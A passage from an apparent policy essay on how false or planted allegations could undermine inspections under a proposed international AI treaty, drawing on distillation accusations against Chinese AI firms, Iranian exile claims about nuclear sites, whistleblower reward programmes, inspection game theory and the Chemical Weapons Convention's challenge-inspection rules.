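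Critics mostly attacked Anthropic's motives and its right to complain. Elon Musk, a competitor of Anthropic, asked how the Chinese companies dared to "steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers", according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In June, after Anthropic made a similar charge against Alibaba, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime called such claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, Chen and Zhang (2026) also quoted him as saying that distillation is common across the industry. Neither man's remarks show that the accounts did not exist. Any replies from the three companies are hard to find.

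The argument over evidence grew sharper in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new Kimi K3. Researchers objected that evidence was lacking, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce agreed with them in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Both were responding to the charge about Kimi K3, which was separate from the one Anthropic had made in February.

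In September, three American security agencies accused the three companies Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as smears, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports. OpenAI had made its own accusation against DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a US congressional committee, which Mahmood describes in written testimony.

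These accusers are not fully independent of one another. Anthropic said it shares technical evidence with the authorities and other AI companies, so the agencies may partly have repeated what it told them. It also has not published the addresses and account records that would let outsiders check its work, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their models gained. Even so, the February charge that people at the three companies used Claude on a large scale through false accounts is probably right, because it is specific and another company reported similar behaviour.

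If inspectors ignored every accuser with something to gain, they would have ignored this charge. They could instead ask the accuser for records. A company that accuses a competitor of misusing its service has the logs and could show them to inspectors in confidence. If it accuses the competitor of hiding chips, it probably has only an employee's word, which is much easier to invent than logs.

### Investors and sellers of intelligence

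An investor can profit from a fall in a company's share price by selling borrowed shares and buying them back for less. Suppose he borrows and sells shares worth $100 million, then spreads a story that the company is hiding a training run. If the price falls by 5%, he can buy the shares back for $95 million and keep about $5 million, less his costs. He keeps that profit even if inspectors clear the company a week later and the price recovers.

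The short seller would need publicity, though, and a confidential report to an inspectorate would give him none. He would have to leak the story or wait for someone to photograph inspectors at the gate. Brokers would also have records of his trades, and a financial regulator could look for unusually large bets placed just before the allegation. He couldn't bet directly against companies with no publicly traded shares, but he could bet against their suppliers. Some short sellers are honest and look for real wrongdoing, bet against the company and then publish what they found.

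A private intelligence firm hired to look for violations at a client's competitor may not be hired again if it finds nothing, so it has a reason to exaggerate a rumour or to avoid questioning a source too closely. After the Second World War, émigrés in Europe sold Western intelligence services so many invented reports about the Soviet bloc that officers called the producers "paper mills". An inspectorate that paid for information, or took it from governments that did, might create a similar market.

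Opponents of the treaty might fabricate reports because a steady supply of unresolved charges would make the treaty look unenforceable, even if nobody believed any particular one. Others might lie to strengthen the treaty. An employee who believes that her laboratory is endangering humanity, but has no proof of a violation, could falsely report 1,000 undeclared chips to bring inspectors in.

### Iranian exiles and the secret nuclear sites

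Exile groups want outsiders to put pressure on the government they oppose, and some have supplied reports of forbidden weapons. The Iraqi National Congress did this, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) has made claims about Iran's nuclear programme for more than twenty years. The NCRI is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled movement that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012.

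The first major claim by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, was also its best. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012) recounts that on 14 August 2002 the group's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Both facilities were real, but the group wrongly said that Natanz would produce nuclear fuel. It was a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges. An American official said that international inspectors who visited in February 2003 were "taken aback" by how advanced it was.

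It is still unclear where the group got its information. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American intelligence already knew about the site. He cites a December 2002 report that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months earlier, which would be before the press conference. Lewis thinks someone leaked the information to the group, which then got the details wrong.

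A 2004 speech by Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, suggests that the group also did some of its own work. In the speech, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006), he said that the group's members had gone to the area around Natanz, taken photographs and collected information by telephone. He also blamed satellites and one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy agency who were spying for other countries. Rouhani had no obvious reason to flatter an enemy of his government, so his account deserves some weight. It is compatible with Lewis's, since the group could have both watched the site and received a leak.

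The group's later claims were much less accurate. In November 2004, it said that Iran had received weapons-grade uranium and a warhead design from the Pakistani smuggler A.Q. Khan and aimed to have a bomb by the middle of 2005, according to Carnegie Endowment (2004). Iran did not have a bomb by then. In 2010, the group announced a secret enrichment site near Qazvin. Antiwar.com's *US* (2010) reports that American officials said they had known about the place for years and it was not nuclear. A State Department spokesman described the group's claims as "some accurate, some not", as quoted in The Nation's *What the ‘Wall Street Journal’ and the MEK Get Very Wrong*.

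In February 2015, while the United States was negotiating a nuclear agreement with Iran, the group said that Iran was enriching uranium deep underground at a site called Lavizan-3 in a Tehran suburb. As evidence, it offered photographs of a lead-lined door and satellite images of the site. Lewis and a colleague found someone who had recently visited, and concluded that the site made identity documents, as Iran said. Arms Control Wonk's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015) also includes an analysis of satellite images by Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, who found no electrical substation, no sign of excavation and no patches of snow melted by warm air escaping from underground halls. The lead lining did not support the claim either, because a few sheets of paper would stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. It is unclear whether the group invented the allegation or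 trusted a bad source.

Similar checks could expose a false claim about a large AI data centre, which would also need a substation and give off a lot of heat. They would be less useful for checking our engineer's report, because her 1,000 chips would draw little more than a megawatt, and many ordinary industrial buildings already have a power supply of that size.

The group made another claim in May 2025, again during talks between Washington and Tehran. According to PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, Jafarzadeh conceded that satellite images of an alleged weapons site did not show the activities he described, but said that sources on the ground had verified them. Outsiders cannot question those sources, so he was asking them to rely on the group's record, which includes Natanz but also Lavizan-3.

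A former Pentagon official makes a more serious accusation in Middle East Forum's *The Incredible Disappearing Mujahidin al-Khalq*. He writes that the MEK often offered fraudulent documents around Washington and that his office intercepted several. He also says the MEK once presented a man as an Iranian named Behbahani, though the man was several inches too short to be Behbahani. If this is right, the group has planted at least one false witness. The official is a fierce critic of the MEK, but he also credits it with exposing Natanz.

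Governments' secret tips about Iran were not obviously better than exiles' claims. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran's Nuclear Aims Unreliable* quotes a senior diplomat at the IAEA who said in 2007 that "pretty much all the intelligence that's come to us has proved to be wrong" since 2002. Inspectors who trusted spy services and ignored exiles would therefore have gained little accuracy, and might have missed a lead like Natanz if no government had chosen to tell them.

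### Does paying insiders produce false reports?

MIRI's drafters left open whether to pay whistleblowers. The best-known model is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. If an informant's original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects. In the year to September 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

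Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received that year, and more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC does not say how many of the 27,000 were false, so its figures cannot show whether the rewards encourage lying. It barred five people from the programme, but for making frivolous claims to a share of an award, not for inventing violations. The two prolific senders show how easily a few people can add to an inspectorate's workload. An AI inspectorate would also have to read such reports, even if it never acted on them.

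The economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo note in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. In their model, larger rewards require tougher penalties for lying, and the scheme works only if courts are good enough at telling true reports from false ones. A new AI inspectorate with few reliable instruments might not be good enough at this.

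Much depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose that it is $1.25 million and that inspectors would wrongly confirm 1% of false reports. If they pay only after confirming a violation, a fabricator can expect

0.01 × $1.25 million = $12,500

If a reward program pays as soon as analysts find a story credible, and analysts believe 30% of false stories, a fabricator can expect $375,000 on average. These figures are invented, but analysts will nearly always be easier to fool than inspectors. Under the SEC's rule, the agency pays only after it has collected the money. In one case in 2025, it approved an award but paid nothing because it had not collected any penalties.

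MIRI's draft would offer asylum before anyone had confirmed the insider's story. This is sensible, because an honest engineer might be in prison by the time inspectors proved her right, but it also gives someone like Curveball what he wants at the start.

There is still a strong argument for rewards. Baker and colleagues point out that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Money and a safe place to live may weaken that loyalty. Whistleblower Network News, a site that supports such payments, says a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that they encourage people to come forward. An inspectorate that offered nothing would probably receive fewer reports from everyone, including the people it most needed to hear from.

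Revenge is harder to design around because the inspectorate doesn't control the reward. A dismissed engineer can get revenge just by having her old employer inspected. She would pass any check on her identity, and she would know which rooms look suspicious. But people with a grudge also report real violations, sometimes because their employer dismissed them for objecting.

### How a state can use someone else's motive

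A hostile state could help someone who is already making a false allegation. It might find a dismissed engineer, pay her travel costs and supply the address that her account lacks. It could do this through a journalist or a private intelligence firm so that she never learned who was helping her. Her motive and employment record would be real, so the state would not have to invent them.

Her motive would also help hide the state's involvement. Investigators who discover that she wanted money or asylum may accept that as the full explanation for the lie and stop looking, even though a person who lies for asylum can also be taking directions from an intelligence service. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer resources than the CIA to search for a hidden sponsor.

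Some observers suspect that states have used the NCRI in this way. Carnegie Endowment (2013) suggested that the group might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. Middle East Forum's *Iran’s Mojahedin-e Khalq Organization Is Now Irrelevant. Will It Disband?*, an opinion piece, argues that Israeli or Saudi intelligence could pass material through the group to hide where it came from. Neither offers proof. If Lewis is right about the 2002 leak, someone used the group to publicise something true, so finding a hidden sponsor would not have shown that the Natanz allegation was false.

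An outside fabricator whom a state helps is less reliable than a trained agent. She may add details that the officials helping her know to be wrong, or sell the story to a newspaper before they are ready. She may also demand more money once she realises how much the story is worth, and each payment would give investigators another way to trace her to the state.

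## When does a false accusation pay, according to game theory?

A state that considers planting a false report has to guess how inspectors will react and what will happen if someone traces the report back to it. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where the result depends on what others choose. Mathematicians have applied it to arms inspections since the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned studies of how to inspect a nuclear test ban. Most of their models concern states that cheat, but they can be extended to states that falsely accuse others of cheating.

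### The inspection game

In the simplest version, a state decides whether to violate a treaty and an inspector tries to catch it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the state nothing for complying, a gain of d for a violation that the inspector misses, and a loss of b for one that the inspector catches. If x is the chance of getting caught, the state should comply when

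x > d / (d + b)

Suppose an undetected violation gains a state 10 and a detected one loses it 40. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Inspectors who never miss a violation can remove the temptation to cheat by inspecting 20% of the time. If they find only half of violations, they must inspect 40% of the time. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If a covert training run gained the state 100 instead of 10, the state would comply only if its chance of getting caught was above 71%.

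When every state complies, inspections cost money and find nothing, so the inspectorate is tempted to cut them, which gives states a reason to cheat again. Avenhaus illustrates the result with ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where passengers ride without paying just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. In the same way, if an inspection costs 1 and catching a violator is worth 20 to the inspectorate, states will cheat 5% of the time. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found a related paradox, that the better a verification technology is, the less often inspectors use it.

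An inspectorate can do better if it announces its policy in advance and keeps to it. If it credibly promised to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, a state with the payoffs above would not cheat at all. But the inspectorate would have to keep paying for visits that found nothing, and its members would have to resist calling them a waste.

False alarms make compliance harder to achieve because they punish honest states. Suppose that a false alarm lowers an honest state's payoff by 20, and that 10% of inspections produce one. An honest state that is always inspected then expects to lose 2, and the chance of catching a cheat has to rise from 20% to 24% to keep it honest. If 30% of inspections produce false alarms, the chance has to rise to 32%. Planted reports that lead to wrong findings would have the same effect.

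### Why a better detector can leave more doubt

Inspectors seldom see a violation directly. Instead, they see evidence that is more likely if a violation has occurred, such as unexplained power use at a building. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, studied what inspectors should believe when a state knows how good their detector is and considers that when deciding whether to cheat. In his model, the detector signals either "guilty" or "innocent", and either signal can be wrong.

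| | Weaker detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal if the state is cheating | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signal if the state is complying | 20% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it is cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it is cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

The better detector misses fewer cheaters and wrongly flags fewer compliant states, yet its alarms leave inspectors less sure that a state has cheated. In 1,000 cases with the weaker detector, about 533 states cheat. It flags 160 of them, along with 93 of the 467 that comply, so about 37% of its alarms are false. With the better detector, only 116 states cheat. It flags 88 of them and 88 of the 884 that comply, so half of its alarms are false. The share is higher because the better detector deters most of the cheating, which leaves fewer cheaters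 to flag.

O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who had demanded verification that left little ambiguity. He thought this was the wrong test, because the better detector in his example reduces cheating by more than three quarters and leaves the inspecting government better off. He also warned that opponents of arms control could use the demand to block worthwhile agreements. In another of his examples, a better detector leads to slightly more cheating (14.3% instead of 12.5%), because the inspecting government becomes more careful about making accusations. O'Neill chose the numbers to prove that these outcomes are possible, and they don't show how common the outcomes are.

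Inspectors should be more sceptical of a report under an AI treaty with good monitoring than under a weak treaty, even when the evidence is equally strong. This scepticism protects innocent states, but it makes inspectors less likely to believe an engineer who has found a real violation. An accuser who wants only to create doubt can still succeed, since a 50% chance that the accused state cheated is enough to sustain a scandal.

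### Adding a player who lies

An inspection game, as defined in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), usually has two players, and a false alarm often harms both. An accuser is a third player who wants the false alarm. A simple three-player model with invented numbers can illustrate how this changes the value of a report.

Let p be the probability of a violation before any report arrives. Let r be the chance that inspectors receive a report if there is a violation, and f the chance that they receive one if there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after a report is

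pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 5% and r is 30%. Of 1,000 states, 50 are cheating and 15 of those have an insider who reports it. The value of the reports depends on how many false ones arrive about the other 950.

| f | True reports | False reports | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 9.5 | 61% |
| 5% | 15 | 47.5 | 24% |
| 10% | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| 30% | 15 | 285 | 5% |

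In the last row, an honest state is just as likely as a cheating one to be reported, so a report leaves the inspectors' estimate that the accused state is cheating at 5%. Some reports are still true, but nobody can tell which. A state that planned to cheat might therefore plant reports about other countries to hide the true one about itself.

An accuser that wants inspections must plant false reports more sparingly. Suppose inspectors visit a site only if they think there is at least a 20% chance of a violation. They will stop responding once f passes about 6.3%, or 60 false reports for every 15 true ones. Some of those 60 would be honest mistakes. If several states planted reports, each would make the others' reports less credible, along with those from real insiders.

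### When planting pays

An accuser should plant a report if

qB > k + tL

Here q is the amount by which the report raises the chance of an inspection, B is the value of the inspection to the accuser, k is the cost of fabricating the report, t is the chance that someone traces it to the accuser, and L is the penalty if that happens. Suppose q is 0.3, B is 100, k is 5 and t is 0.1. The accuser's expected gain is 30, and its expected cost is 5 plus a tenth of the penalty. The penalty would have to reach 250, two and a half times the value of the inspection, to make planting the report unprofitable.

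Investigators can lower that figure by getting better at tracing sponsors.

| Chance of tracing the report | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |

Probably no group of states would impose a penalty of 2,500 on a great power, but one might impose a penalty of 50. The figures also assume that the accuser gains only from an inspection. If the publicity were worth 10 whether or not inspectors went, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of tracing would rise from 250 to 350.

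Heavy penalties can also deter honest governments from reporting violations. Suppose investigators wrongly conclude 5% of the time that an honest accuser planted its report. With a penalty of 250, that accuser can expect to lose 12.5 by speaking up, so it may keep quiet about a real violation if exposing it is worth less than that.

So far q has been fixed, but inspectors and accusers would adapt to each other. If planting false reports is worthwhile, accusers will do more of it until reports are barely worth following up, and inspectors will then ignore some of them. The situation settles when inspectors follow up reports just often enough for the accuser to break even, which happens when q = (k + tL)/B. With a penalty of 100, inspectors can follow up 15% of reports. With 250 they can follow up 30%, and with 950 all of them. Raising the penalty doesn't make planted reports any rarer until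 it reaches 950, but it helps by letting inspectors respond to more of the true ones.

Inspectors may not be able to ignore so many reports if they are short of time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries that each pay for monitoring to deter the other from advancing in secret. Their stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. They can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, they can't sustain it at all.

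Gan stresses that the figures are illustrative, and the model doesn't include false reports. But planted reports would make monitoring more expensive, and Gan's example is very sensitive to that cost. A shorter time to respond would also push inspectors to act on weaker evidence, which would raise q and make planting more attractive in the later years of a pause.

### Why a rival's word is worth so little

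Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it. Whether the receiver should believe it depends on how closely their interests align. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey information, but only imprecisely.

Suppose that a friendly government knows how serious a suspected violation is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. It wants the inspectors to rate the violation 0.1 higher than it really is. If it gave exact figures, the inspectors would learn to subtract the exaggeration, the government would exaggerate more, and the figures would become worthless. But the inspectors could believe it if it said only "minor" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. They would take "minor" to mean about 0.15 and "serious"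 to mean about 0.65. A government that saw a violation of exactly 0.3 would want them to think 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it would gain nothing by choosing the wrong word.

A rival that wants the target inspected whether or not it has cheated can't inform inspectors by accusing it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action. Such a sender would make the same claim whether it was true or false, so the receiver should ignore it. This helps explain why an accuser would speak through a supposed engineer, who seems to want an inspection only if there really are 1,000 undeclared chips in the building. Inspectors can believe someone with that motive.

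Most rivals have more mixed motives. According to the slides, senders and receivers share some interests more often than one might think. A rival that values the treaty has some reason to be truthful, because it would rather see inspectors catch real cheats than waste their visits. But inspectors may not know whether they are dealing with that kind of rival or with one that wants to wreck the treaty and has no reason to be truthful.

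A third party can also use cheap talk to set two others against each other. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two players who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action while an "extremist" tries to influence them. In an earlier version, Baliga and Sjöström mention Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, as a possible extremist. Some players are hawks or doves whatever happens, but moderates act on what they expect the other side to do. If each side wants to match the other's hawkishness, a hawkish extremist can make conflict more likely with a single public message.

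Under an AI treaty, the message might be a newspaper story about a hidden Chinese data centre. Washington might prepare to leave the treaty in case the story was true. Beijing might then prepare to leave too, even if it knew the story was false, because it expected Washington to leave. A confidential report to inspectors is less likely to start such a spiral, although under MIRI's draft, both capitals would receive the report anyway. A hawkish extremist can use this method only if each side tends to become more aggressive when the other does, rather than backing down.

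### How closely inspectors should follow a report

Inspectors could counter planted reports by responding to fewer reports, but they also need real insiders to come forward, and a state that can guess who reported it may punish that person. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three players: someone who may misbehave, a monitor who may report it, and a principal who decides whether to intervene. The principal cannot verify the report, and the accused can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

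If a principal intervenes only after a report, the intervention reveals that the monitor spoke. Monitors who foresee this stay silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the principal has to respond less than fully to reports, so that interventions reveal less about what monitors reported.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an engineer reports her employer. If the inspectorate visits only after a report, an employer that gets a visit knows she reported. If it instead visits half of the sites it has a report about and a random 20% of the others, out of 100 such sites it visits 15 after a report and 14 without one. A visit then means only a 52% chance that she reported. The employer may still punish her, but it risks punishing a loyal employee.

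The same policy would also reduce the incentive to plant allegations. A report would raise the chance of a visit from 20% to 50%, so q would be 0.3, and a penalty of 250 would be enough to deter planting in the earlier example. If inspectors visited only after reports and followed up every one, q would be 1 and the penalty would have to be 950. The random visits would also deter cheating, since 20% was the threshold in the first inspection game.

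This trade-off is surprisingly favorable, but honest states would have to admit inspectors to buildings that nobody had accused them of misusing. Governments with secrets to protect would resist that more than they would resist an occasional challenge inspection. Half of the true reports would also go without a visit.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also point out that what people report depends on how the principal behaves. An inspectorate that received no reports about a country could not conclude that the country was complying, because the country's engineers might be afraid to report violations.

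Another way to protect an insider would be to keep her report secret until a second person makes the same accusation. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find that a similar rule for two potential accusers removes the risk of retaliation against a lone accuser. But it also lets people accuse with impunity, which replaces the problem of missed offences with that of false accusations. In their model, such a rule can never produce both highly informative reports and few offences. A state with the resources to plant one engineer could perhaps plant a second to make the same accusation.

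Pei and Strulovici also found that the risk of retaliation can make reports more informative when witnesses tend to know the same things, and less informative when one witness knowing something makes it less likely that the other does. Engineers in the same building would probably know the same things, so some risk would discourage them from making accusations lightly. Protecting whistleblowers from all retaliation could therefore make their reports less informative, though that hardly justifies leaving an engineer to face prison.

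### Whom to punish

The penalty L matters only if investigators can identify the state behind a planted report. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) study a similar problem in cyberwarfare, where a country may not know who attacked it. It can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, as Washington prepared for a possible attack on Iraq to back up the UN inspectors there, the Pentagon found that intruders were taking data from its networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The team found a room full of servers, and the intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli.

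The same reasoning applies to planted reports if we treat a planted report as the attack and the penalty as the retaliation. The main result is that suspicion of one state protects the others. Suppose investigators know that either state A or state B planted a report, and that A plants eight reports for every two that B plants. Without further evidence, the chance that B did it is 20%. If A starts planting 16 for every two by B, that chance falls to 11%. B is now less likely to face a penalty, so it has more reason to plant reports too. Under an AI treaty, a smaller power might escape blame this way because investigators suspect the United States or China.

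B could also leave clues that point to A. Baliga and colleagues expect attackers to imitate states that are known to be aggressive or whose attacks are usually easy to detect and attribute. Evidence against such a state is normally right, so investigators have less reason to suspect a trick. American officials said Russian military intelligence routed a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through internet addresses in North Korea, which was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

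Better forensic tools usually help, but they can make attacks more frequent. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* gives an example in which an alarm goes off 75% of the time when there is an attack and 25% of the time when there isn't. The defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms, and the attacker strikes a quarter of the time. Then the tools improve, so that a quarter of attacks leave conclusive proof, half set off an ambiguous alarm and the rest still go unnoticed. Because the clearest attacks no longer produce ambiguous alarms, those alarms become weaker evidence. The defender retaliates after only a third of them, and the attacker strikes a third of the time instead of a quarter.

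If investigators sometimes found conclusive proof of who had planted a report, a suspected state could point to the lack of such proof in its own case, and other governments might let it off. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters attacks better if it commits in advance to how it will respond. Treaty members could do this by agreeing beforehand how much evidence they need to punish a state for planting a report. Reducing false alarms always helps in their model, and for planted reports this means not mistaking honest errors for lies. If investigators often accused sincere insiders of working for a foreign state, a correct accusation would carry less weight.

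### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured how often states would plant reports under an AI treaty, how often insiders would speak up, or how often investigators would find a sponsor. The values of p, r, f and t are therefore guesses, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. The gains are just as uncertain. A government might disagree with its own intelligence service about whether a disruptive inspection was worth 100 or 10.

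The simple models above also treat each player as one mind that remembers everything it knows. American intelligence did not work that way before the Iraq war. The CIA, for example, lost track of the DIA's warning about the Iraqi major. An agency like this would unknowingly use the wrong f in the formula for belief after a report.

An accuser may also half-believe its own story. China may have believed its germ-warfare charges in Korea at first and continued making them after learning they were false. The condition for planting assumes that a government knows the report is false and calculates its odds, so it fits deliberate fabrication by an intelligence service better than the behaviour of officials who never ask whether a useful rumour is true.

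Most of these calculations also cover only a single report. The same governments would deal with each other for years, so a state caught lying might not be believed when it later reported a real violation. That risk could deter false allegations even without a formal penalty. It would be a much weaker deterrent for a state about to leave the treaty, since that state would no longer need its reputation there.

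Small changes in the rules of such a game can also overturn its results, and adding a liar is a larger change than the one in the following example. Avenhaus compares two versions of a problem in which an inspector makes one surprise visit during the year. The inspector should choose one particular date if the state can see whether the visit has taken place, but a random date if it cannot. Avenhaus concludes that even someone who has studied many inspection problems can hardly predict the solution to a slightly different one.

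## Do the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules deter abusive requests?

MIRI's drafters took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its rules against abusive requests, which are in Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody can say from experience whether the rules work. As written, they would be much better at stopping a crudely abusive request than one based on a convincing planted report.

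### Making a request

A government that suspects another of cheating "should, whenever possible" first ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also ask through the OPCW's Executive Council, which must pass the question on within 24 hours and can have experts examine the reply. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can request a special session of the Council.

Governments disagree about whether they must go through these steps before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that they must, according to Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European Union disagrees, and the text supports its view that an accuser can skip them. Article IX protects the right to request an inspection in the same sentence that encourages talks. The negotiators also weakened an earlier draft, which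 said that members "shall" make every effort to clarify a problem.

The accuser then sends its request to the Council and to the OPCW's Director-General. The accuser must not make unfounded requests and must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006) lists what a request must contain, including the size and type of the site, the provision that the target may have broken, and the nature and circumstances of the suspected violation.

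The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser fix it if it isn't. Article IX doesn't require the Director-General to judge whether the evidence is true. It also doesn't require a particular kind of evidence, so a government could base a request on the word of one supposed insider.

### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it requires three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the target takes part in the decision.

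If the accuser and the accused both have seats on the Council, 39 members can vote. Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, because the threshold is a share of all members and not just of those who vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least nine of the 39 don't vote against it. As Asada points out, members who abstain or fail to turn up in effect help the accuser.

Greengarden applied this to Syria in April 2018. He counted 12 Council members, including the United States, Britain and France, that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the American-led air strikes. If those three had requested an inspection together, none of them could have voted, but the other nine would have been enough to keep the Council from blocking the request.

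The rule makes it hard for a violator's friends to block an inspection, but it also lets a hostile accuser obtain one almost as easily as an honest accuser could. Asada notes that Cuba could request an inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. To stop the inspection, the United States would have to find 31 governments willing to call the request frivolous or abusive within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the Council has to approve an inspection before it can start.

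A request based on a planted report would be especially hard for the Council to block in 12 hours. A detailed story from someone who seems to have worked at the site doesn't look frivolous. If a government invented the story, the request may well be abusive, but the Council would have to find that out before the deadline. American intelligence agencies withdrew Curveball's reports only years after they began receiving them.

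### What managed access protects

Once an inspection begins, the target can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. Asada gives examples of what it can do:

- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit inspectors to a certain number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose

If the target hides something this way, it must show by other means that the hidden object is irrelevant. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

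The target also has time to prepare. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the site, and it doesn't have to let them inside until 108 hours after they arrive, about five days after the notice. Meanwhile, the target must record vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors reach it and take over. The inspectors can also collect air and soil samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the outside of the site.

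Five days may be acceptable for chemical weapons, because their production leaves traces that are hard to clean up, but it would be too long for many AI violations. A company could delete its logs in minutes. It could also remove the 125 or so servers that hold our engineer's 1,000 chips, unless someone reliable was watching the exits. MIRI's draft allows 24 hours.

Logging off the computers would also hinder an inspection more at a data centre than at a chemical plant. A chemical inspector can swab a reaction vessel without looking at a screen. With the computers logged off, an AI inspector could still count chips but couldn't tell whether they had been used for a covert training run.

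Managed access probably deters some abuse, because it makes an inspection less valuable to a government that wants the target's secrets. It doesn't deter a government that wants publicity, and may even help that government, because the inspectors' final report has to assess how much access the target gave. A target that covered half its equipment for good reasons could still look evasive.

### The review afterwards

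After the inspectors report, the Council reviews whether the target broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to make the request. The accuser and the target can both take part in this review.

If the Council finds abuse, it must "examine whether" the accuser should bear any of the inspection's costs, so it could find that a government had abused the treaty and still charge it nothing. Article IX also lets the Council take "appropriate measures to redress the situation", which might cover something harsher, but paying inspection costs is the only penalty the article specifies for abuse.

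The penalty applies only to abuse, so a government that honestly believed a false report should have nothing to pay, even if the inspectors found an empty building. This protects honest accusers, but a dishonest government can also claim that it believed its source. The Council would then need evidence of what its officials knew.

### The stricter rules of the nuclear test ban

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban were more worried about abuse than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members to approve an inspection before it can start, and it lists heavier penalties for abusive requests.

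| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1997 | No |
| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to start one |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Can the accuser or target vote? | No | No |
| Basis for a request | All appropriate information | Data from the monitoring network, technical intelligence or both |
| Penalties named for abuse | A possible charge for costs | Paying for preparations, losing the right to request inspections for a time, losing the right to sit on the Council for a time |

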